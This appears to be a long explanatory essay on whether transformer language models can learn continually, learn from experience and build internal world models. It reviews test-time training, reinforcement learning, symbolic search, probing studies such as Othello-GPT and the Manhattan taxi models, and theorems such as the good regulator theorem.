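In test-time training, part of a network keeps learning while the network processes text. Gated DeltaNet, a simple version, is already in use. Its memory $S$ should return the value $v_t$ when given the key $k_t$, so its squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$. Apart from the fading, the layer's standard update is exactly one training step of size $\beta_t$ to reduce that error. A hybrid model with such layers therefore trains a small memory on every text it processes. Nested learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, extends the idea to a range of memories that update at different rates, from every token to very rarely.

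Gated DeltaNet made Olmo Hybrid more efficient to train, but without attention it was unreliable in Allen-Zhu's birth-year test. Its memory also normally starts empty in each new conversation, so it doesn't let a model carry experience from one conversation to the next.

Lasting changes require updates to the main parameters, and these can damage what the model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, both equal to 1, and answers a question by adding up the weights it activates. Question A activates both, so the answer is 2. Question B activates only the first, so the answer is 1. If the right answer to A changes to 4, an ordinary training step raises both weights to 2. This corrects the answer to A but also changes the answer to B from 1 to 2, even though the network received no new information about B.

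Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". His first remedy is to give every weight its own step size, which the system learns from experience. In the example, a small step size for the first weight would keep it almost unchanged, so the second would rise to 3 and both answers would be right. His second remedy is continual backpropagation. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and Sutton argues that it gradually loses the variety they provide. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training shows which are useful.

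Sutton has not yet combined the two remedies, but he hopes to do so over the next couple of years. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab, which he founded with Javed, aims to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current memory chips.

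A cruder method is already in commercial use. Javed says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights with a large batch at once. Averaging over many people limits the damage to old knowledge, but the model can't learn one person's preferences this way.

Neither approach requires developers to give up the transformer. Javed thinks the new algorithms could work for large language models, as long as developers train a new model with them from the start. If he is right, the fixed parameters are a limitation of the training method.

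### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

The third complaint concerns where knowledge comes from. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, argues that imitating people can produce competence in many subjects but probably not superhuman intelligence (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They write that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that those data do not contain new theorems and technologies. An agent that learns from its own actions gets new data for as long as it acts, and the data improve as the agent improves.

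The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by interacting with a proof checker.

They want four changes.

- An agent should live in one long stream of experience, so that it can adapt over months or years and pursue distant goals.
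- It should act on the world through tools, sensors and machines as well as by writing to people.
- Its rewards should come from results. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a better reward comes from someone who has eaten the cake.
- It should plan by predicting what its actions will do, and should not have to reason in human terms.

The rewards matter most to the argument. If a human judge scores every idea before anyone tries it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the judge undervalues. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago. Such an agent might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

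The claim that progress from human data alone was slowing looked reasonable in April 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved for two years. It looks weaker now that the loss is falling quickly again. Silver and Sutton also write that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, already provides a strong enough foundation for their programme. Their paper is therefore about how to train a system, and it doesn't call for replacing the transformer.

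### Sutton's objection to language models

In the interview with Patel, Sutton also says that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He says it has no goal, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

Training text contains experiments followed by their results and commands followed by a computer's output, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict some events. Sutton's claim that language models don't predict what will happen is therefore too strong. He is right that these events are mostly the results of other people's actions, and a model in ordinary use doesn't update its parameters when its predictions turn out to be wrong.

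Sutton now regards language models as both a positive and a negative example of "The Bitter Lesson". They made good use of enormous computation but depend on human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He also rejects synthetic training data as "a big mistake", because the real world is vastly more complex than anything a program can imitate. Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data are useful.

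Patel asks why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton concedes that it could in principle, but says that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had trained on them.

However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier reinforcement learning systems never progressed from such closed problems to open-ended ones, and that language models got their breadth from human data. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs. The evidence is therefore stronger for moving beyond human data than for starting without it.

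Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a test of the stronger view. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round ever, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the people it has since hired worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company will use Google's cloud to build "superlearners" by reinforcement learning. Transformer does not expect Ineffable to have a product for a long time, so the funding so far shows only that investors are confident in the method.

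### How far reinforcement learning answers the objection

Language models have moved towards Silver and Sutton's programme as reinforcement learning has grown from a minor part of their training into a major one. When a model writes a program and a computer runs the tests, the reward depends on what the program does rather than on a person's opinion of it. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's reasoning model, which was trained this way, as an early sign of the transition.

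On their account, most training still consists of separate tasks, and little carries over from one to the next. They also say that the rewards work best where a program can check the answer, which excludes much of medicine, management and ordinary life, and that models still reason largely in human language, which is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought. Transformer adds that most of what these models know still comes from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning refines how they use it.

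A technical gap concerns long tasks. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and learns only whether it passed or failed, the result carries at most one bit of information. Reading 10,000 tokens of text at Chinchilla's loss of 2.85 bits per token provides up to 28,500 bits, although much of that is unpredictable detail. Sutton's remedy, temporal-difference learning, gives feedback along the way. The agent learns a value function $V$, which estimates its future reward from each state, and after each step it computes

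$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $r_{t+1}$ is any immediate reward and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If capturing a piece in chess raises the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, then with $\gamma = 1$ the move earns a signal of 0.2 at once, long before the game ends. Sutton adds that an agent should learn most of what it knows from everything it observes, by predicting the consequences of its actions, and only a small part from reward.

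These are gaps in training, and developers could close them while keeping a pretrained transformer. Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning includes adapting in context without changing the weights. By that definition, an agent that kept useful notes for a year would be learning from experience, though Sutton has set a stricter standard in recent interviews.

### The argument for symbolic procedures

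Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks should be combined with symbols and explicit rules. A rule such as "reverse the list" applies to any list, even one with items nobody has seen before, while a network trained on examples may fail on lists that are longer or stranger than those it was trained on. Rules are also easy to inspect. But someone has to write or find them, and the rule-based systems of the 1970s broke down on cases their designers had not foreseen.

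In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a system that searches for short programs without using a neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks, taking 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per task. They consider this comparable to the three best entries in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, although those entries were tested on a different, private set of tasks. Combined with the winning neural system of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The symbolic system's own score is low, so the results support adding symbolic search to neural networks, as Case and Danger recommend, more than they support replacing the networks.

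Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, thinks language models need symbolic procedures to have new ideas. He compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however dense the weave. He thinks a model can recombine what it has stored but can't form new concepts after training. His company cites its system's design for a strong, light and flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing. The writer and editor at the publication Transformer each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, which they, as non-experts, found passable. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that Cao's system can do something an ordinary language model can't.

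### New ideas in mathematics

Recent mathematics refutes the broad claim that language models can only repeat what people have already found. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis or of VP ≠ VNP existed when the models were trained. A defender of Cao could reply that a new proof may only rearrange old concepts, and that Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. But human mathematicians also build on existing concepts and one another's suggestions. If an arrangement they had failed to find since 1859 doesn't count as a new idea, then the claim that models can't produce new ideas has become very narrow.

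The Riemann proof also supports part of the symbolic argument, because Lean, a symbolic procedure, checked it. A language model working with a proof checker is already the kind of combination Marcus and Cao recommend, and it didn't require a new architecture.

Sutton gave a better defence before these results appeared. He told Patel that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, so a system can work out the consequences of a step without observing the world. In an empirical subject, it has to learn what its actions do. Epoch AI's test of AI research fits this distinction, since the models had to learn from experiments and fell far short of the human method. But the test covered a single task and used earlier models than the mathematical results did. A stronger test would be whether a language model can make a comparable discovery in biology or materials science, where it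 would have to learn from experiments whose results nobody can calculate in advance.

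## Evidence for world models inside transformers

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale mental model of reality and use it to try out actions before taking them. Five years later Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which suggested that they had a map of the maze rather than a memorised list of turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes both ideas and says that whether language models have anything similar is contested. LeCun holds that models that write one token at a time lack world models in principle. Researchers have tested this claim by training small transformers on artificial worlds simple enough that the correct map is known and can be used for comparison.

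### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a transformer has read the first 20 moves of a board game. Its activity at that point is a list of several hundred numbers. Researchers record these lists for many games, pair each list with the true board, and train a probe to predict what is on each square. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers by fixed weights and add them up, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

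If the probe works on new games, the network's activity contains enough information to recover the board. This doesn't by itself show that the network works out the board. The moves determine the board, so a network that only kept a record of the moves would contain the same information, and a powerful probe could work out the board from that record. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes and by running the same probe on an untrained network. But even if the network does work out the board, that information may not affect which move it outputs.

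An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds in its activity. Researchers alter the activity until the probe reads a different board, leave the input moves unchanged and let the network finish its computation. If the output now fits the altered board, the later layers must be using that part of the activity. Any large disturbance will change the output somehow, so careful studies also try random edits of the same size for comparison.

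### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both tests to Othello, a game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it at both ends. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, and the network was not told that a board existed or which squares were adjacent. After training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memory of whole games can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

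At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained network, so the first probe was mostly detecting something that training had produced.

Li and colleagues then edited the network's activity in 1,000 positions so that the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 2.68 moves were wrong or missing without the edit, and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not arise in any legal game, and the average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game had led to such a board, so memorised sequences of moves are an unlikely explanation.

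Linear probes did badly in this study, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network labels a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, not by its colour. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights cannot reliably identify its colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right 99.6% of the time, against about 75% for "black", "white" or "empty". Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity changed its moves as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits. When a probe fails, the network may therefore still represent the information, but in different terms from those the researchers tested.

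Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled boards, so the finding extends beyond one small network. However, it concerns only the current state of the board, and Othello-GPT can name legal moves without planning several moves ahead.

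### The taxi model and its impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as an origin and a destination followed by directions such as "N" or "SW". They trained one model only on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if distances were slightly different, and a third on random walks.

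All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and a linear probe found the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that chose columns at random and kept no record of the board would make a legal choice in over 99% of positions.

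They therefore devised tests that would expose a faulty map:

- To draw the map implied by a model's routes, they generated rides between 6,400 random pairs of points and used real streets wherever these fitted. Even the random-walk model produced streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct rides at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.
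- The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.
- The detour test replaces some of the model's turns with other legal turns. With 1% of turns replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its routes with three-quarters of its turns replaced at random, and 51% when the replacements were the legal turns it considered least likely.

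Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map. They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games passed the compression and detour tests, while the one trained on championship games failed both. The older tests had found little difference between them.

### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activity of the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. The resulting direction serves as the intersection's signature. By comparing activity on new rides with these signatures, they decoded 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

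Vafa and colleagues had already found positions in this model with a probe, so the interventions are more important evidence. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's signature and added the other's, a procedure they call teleportation. The model then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes. It chose that turn in 0% of scenes without the edit, and in 8% when they used the signatures of random intersections.

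The model also encodes how streets connect the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues trained eight probes, one for each direction of travel, to predict the signature of the intersection that a turn would lead to. At intersections kept out of their training, the probes identified the right one of 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time. The researchers also inserted an intersection's signature, supplied a turn and measured which signature grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the signature of the correct next intersection. The network encodes both states and how actions change them, so it is a world model in the full sense, though of a very simple world.

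The model tracks the taxi by relying on the positions it has recently computed. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those positions from the model's activity on rides of about 30 turns, its accuracy in locating the taxi fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the turns had little effect on accuracy.

The model chooses among legal turns using a "goal compass", a two-dimensional part of its activity that encodes the direction to the destination. Setting the compass to another direction made the taxi travel that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. Removing the compass left more than 99% of turns legal but reduced the share of the longest trips that reached their destination from 94% to 23%. Because the compass gives only a direction and not a planned route, the model's good navigation is weak evidence that it searches its map for the best route.

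### Why an accurate map produced illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues call the rides behind the reconstructed map the stress test, because they are much longer than those in the training data. The model made an illegal turn in 8.5% of them. Most of these errors come from signatures that overlap:

1. The 4,516 signatures lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they cannot all point in unrelated directions. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, a signature overlaps with its closest neighbour by 0.67 on average.
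2. At each turn, the model writes the signature of the current intersection into its activity with some strength $w$. Another intersection, whose signature overlaps by $c$, then registers at strength $cw$ even though the taxi isn't there.
3. The activity also contains noise. If noise raises the wrong intersection's reading by more than $w(1-c)$, that intersection becomes the most active.
4. The active intersection raises the probability of turns that are legal there. If these are not legal at the taxi's real position, the model may make an illegal turn.

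When the model locates the taxi correctly, $w$ is typically around 430. At that value, it takes 142 units of noise to confuse the taxi's position with a neighbour at $c = 0.67$, and 267 to confuse it with an intersection at $c = 0.38$, so noise of 155 units is enough only for the first error. If $w$ falls to 244, the median in one common type of failure, the second error takes only 151 units, so the same noise is enough for it too.

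When the model confuses two nearby intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, because it tends to give similar signatures to intersections with the same legal turns. The record of recent positions then helps it recover the correct location. The illegal turns come from confusing intersections that are farther apart. The signal is especially weak late in a ride when the destination is still far away, and noise grows as the ride gets longer. States with at least 60 turns completed and 20 to go made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of stress rides, but 57% of the illegal turns happened there.

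Edits to the activity support this account. Removing the noise while keeping the correct signature reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

The low compression scores have a similar cause. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the model correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from fewer than five turns away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The low scores therefore reflect the model's trouble with long continuations rather than a failure to recognise the shared intersection.

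### What remains of the 2024 result

The reanalysis shows that, at least for the random-walk model, impossible routes don't imply an incoherent map. Someone with a perfect map who has lost track of where they are will also give impossible directions. But the model is still unreliable, and overlapping signatures only partly explain why. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct signature after every turn, the share of fully legal stress rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, completed detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The model therefore fails on more than a quarter of detours even when it keeps receiving its true position.

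The criticism also holds for the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. The table includes two later models from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). All the figures come from Beckmann and colleagues' tests, in which the detours use the least likely legal turns.

| Training | Parameters | Intersections decoded | Streets recovered | Legal stress rides | Detours completed | Compression |
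|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 89 million | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Nearly shortest routes | 1.5 billion | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, narrower network | 88 million | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| The same, also predicting its own next state | 88 million | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.56 |

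The shortest-path model finds the true shortest route on 97% of ordinary trips, yet its map is poor. Its goal compass does work, so a sense of direction and patterns in the training routes may be enough for those trips. The model clearly predicts very well without the world model one would expect.

Among these models, the data mattered more than size. Of two networks with the same design and 1.5 billion parameters, the one trained on random walks learned much more about the city than the one trained on nearly shortest routes. The random walks were more varied, but they also contained nearly three times as many tokens, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Because tracking a position benefits from depth, Teoh and colleagues kept 48 layers but made them much narrower, and found that extra width hardly helped. Their smaller network did better on the stress and detour tests than the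 one with 1.5 billion parameters, although the two encode the map about equally well. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how reliably each network uses its map.

The last row gives some support to LeCun's view that the training task matters. The model that was also trained to predict its own next internal state encoded the streets best. But its behaviour improved only slightly, and it was still a transformer trained partly on next-token prediction.

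### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Even a good world model may not be the one that researchers hoped for. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicts where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems, because it gives the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

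Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further on small sets of examples to predict new quantities that depend on masses, positions and velocities. A model that used Newton's law should learn such quantities from only a few examples and give similar answers for similar states. Instead, the transformer often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones.

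They also trained it to predict the force itself, and used software to find a formula that fitted its answers. The formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of similar cases. Its answers led the software to Newton's law in all five samples.

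Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in Othello, where a model further trained to output the board often got some squares wrong, yet the wrong board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They take this as a sign that models group states by what may come next rather than by what the states are. The signatures in the taxi model show the same tendency, but that model also has an accurate map, and the tendency makes its errors less harmful. Some of their other results are more favourable to the models. For example, when the transformer learned to judge which player had more discs, earlier training on Othello games raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%.

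Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit model failed because of how its designers set it up. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network starts training with no information about which bins are close together, so it has to learn this from the data. It did so only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute $1/r^2$.

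In a simplified version of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map of positions follows

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, seven times as many bins require about 9.5 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of more data later slowed markedly, while reducing the number to 128 improved the map dramatically.

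They then gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make it robust to its own errors. It predicted orbits well but still did not favour Newton's law. Given the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only the last two positions, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the force. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse reliably, but they are enough to calculate the next step from the force.

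This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but the evidence comes from linear probes, so it doesn't establish that the network would use the forces in a new task. Critics of scaling can also point out that the version with 100 positions made the more accurate predictions, so a developer who chose the lowest error would have chosen Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. The researchers got Newton's law by restricting the network in a way they already knew would suit it. A defender of scaling can answer that Branwen's argument requires varied data, and that training on orbits alone doesn't favor forces over ellipses.

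### Evidence from large language models

Large language models train on varied data, including physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the remaining positions were poor. These models can state Newton's law of gravitation, so they apparently failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

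Studies from 2026 offer better evidence about what happens inside such models. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's activity for the seven possible answers forms a ring in the order of the week. When they moved the activity along this ring, the model's answer passed through the days in between. Moving it in a straight line across the ring made the answer jump between days that are not adjacent. They found similar results for months, letters and ages. The model's answers therefore depend on the arrangement as a whole, but an ordered list of weekdays is much simpler than an environment an agent has to act in.

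Behavioural tests are less encouraging. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that most language models fail to plan a path through a grid maze unless the prompt explicitly tells them to reason. Their success also depends on how the prompt describes the maze, whereas a model with a robust map should cope with any equivalent description.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues show how a language model can have a map and still fail a test that requires using it. They placed the names of fruits on a grid and gave the model a random walk across it as a list of 48 to 80 names. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of another, given a few pairs of fruits as examples of the rule. Michael Lepori and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that both open and closed models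 fail this task, even when a map of the grid forms in their internal activity.

Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 complete worked examples to the prompt, each with the fruits in new places. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, which came from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models they studied most closely, a probe could read the grid equally well with or without the examples, so the map had not improved. With the examples, the map moved to a different part of the models' activity, almost at right angles to the old one. Compared with erasing a random part of the same size, erasing the map also did more damage with the examples than without them, so the models relied on it more.

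These Qwen3 models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot run probes and interventions on closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because these methods need direct access to a network's activity. The evidence about what the most capable language models represent therefore remains mostly behavioural.

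## Proofs that capable systems must model their environment

According to several theorems, any system that performs well enough must contain a model of its environment, whatever its architecture. These results are more general than those from probes and interventions, which show what one network has learned about one environment. Some of the theorems are about agents that pursue goals, some are about predictors, and some are about different models that make the same predictions. They all assume that the system already performs well, so they don't establish whether transformers can reach that level.

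### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that designing a regulator requires modeling the system it regulates. By their theorem, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with that system, meaning that the two share the same structure.

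Suppose a regulator controls a heater to keep a room at a steady temperature while the weather changes. Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the temperature, which is low when the temperature varies little. If two heater settings work equally well on a frosty day, a regulator that switches between them is needlessly complicated. The simplest successful regulator therefore always uses the same setting for the same weather. Conant and Ashby treat this rule, which assigns a setting to each kind of weather, as a model of the weather.

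Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this proves little. The regulator's response must be a fixed function of the state, but that function may be constant. In a well-insulated room, one heater setting might suit every kind of weather. A heater stuck at that setting would then count as a model of the weather, even though its setting doesn't depend on the weather. Even a rule that varies the setting with the weather can't predict whether it will snow tomorrow.

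The 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still debate whether it proves what its title claims, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks but apparently contain no model. Their replacement theorem is about how an observer can interpret a successful regulator, which is a weaker result than showing that the regulator contains a predictive model.

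### What a general agent must encode

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger result. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

The environment has a finite number of states. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability $p$. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions and can eventually reach any state from any other. Here a world model is a set of estimates, one $\hat{p}$ for each transition probability $p$.

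The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth $n$ is a fixed sequence of up to $n$ of these. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses can work out the transition probabilities to within

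$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error at goal depth $n = 11$ is at most $\sqrt{0.5/9}$, or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At $n = 101$ the maximum error falls to $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075. Even an agent that usually fails, with a failure rate of 0.9, must encode an equally accurate model if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 901.

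Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.01, the limit on the error at $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while ignoring a 1% risk.

### How either-or goals reveal the model

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent must push the door ten times, returning to its starting position after each push. It can aim for the door to open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. The table shows the chance of success for several values of $r$.

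| $r$ | At most $r$ openings | More than $r$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A perfect agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when $r$ reaches 7. If the door opened 40% of the time, the agent would switch at 4. An observer who sees only the agent's first actions can therefore estimate how often the door opens. If the agent only has to achieve half the best possible success rate, it may choose wrongly when $r$ is 6 or 7, so the estimate is less exact. More pushes make the estimate more precise, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

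Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

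The method doesn't require access to a network's activity, so in principle it would work on a closed language model. But someone would first have to describe the environment as a list of states and show that the model reliably pursues these unusual goals.

A sceptic can object that the assumption contains most of the conclusion. An agent that always picks the better of two bets on how often a door will open must have information about how often it opens. Richens and colleagues can reply that the result is still informative, because people can measure competence more easily than they can inspect an agent's knowledge. The proof also needs only a small set of goals, and other sets of simple tasks would probably work too, but the agent must be competent across the whole set. The taxi model trained on shortest routes, for instance, fails at detours, so it can have a poor map without contradicting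 the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses the model. The information is in the agent's choices, but the agent need not consult a map or compare plans. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a general agent without it learning a model, and they see this as a reason to build a model in explicitly, as LeCun proposes. An advocate of scaling can use the same theorem to argue that a transformer trained on enough long tasks would have to acquire a model even if nobody designed one. The theorem supports both arguments because it applies to any system that succeeds and doesn't specify how to train one.

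### When an agent needs no model

A second theorem covers short-sighted agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Suppose one button opens the door more often than another. An agent that gets a single press needs to know only which button is better, so it makes the same choice whether the two work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, we can't infer useful bounds on any transition probability from its choices, so a short-sighted agent doesn't need a world model.

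An agent may also need less knowledge to pursue many goals in one environment than to adapt when that environment changes. If a thermometer's reading always matches the temperature of the room, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this to predict what happens when someone holds a match to the thermometer. Richens and a colleague proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must learn a causal model. The 2025 theorem doesn't show that an agent needs one, so even a highly capable agent could lack knowledge that its usual goals don't require.

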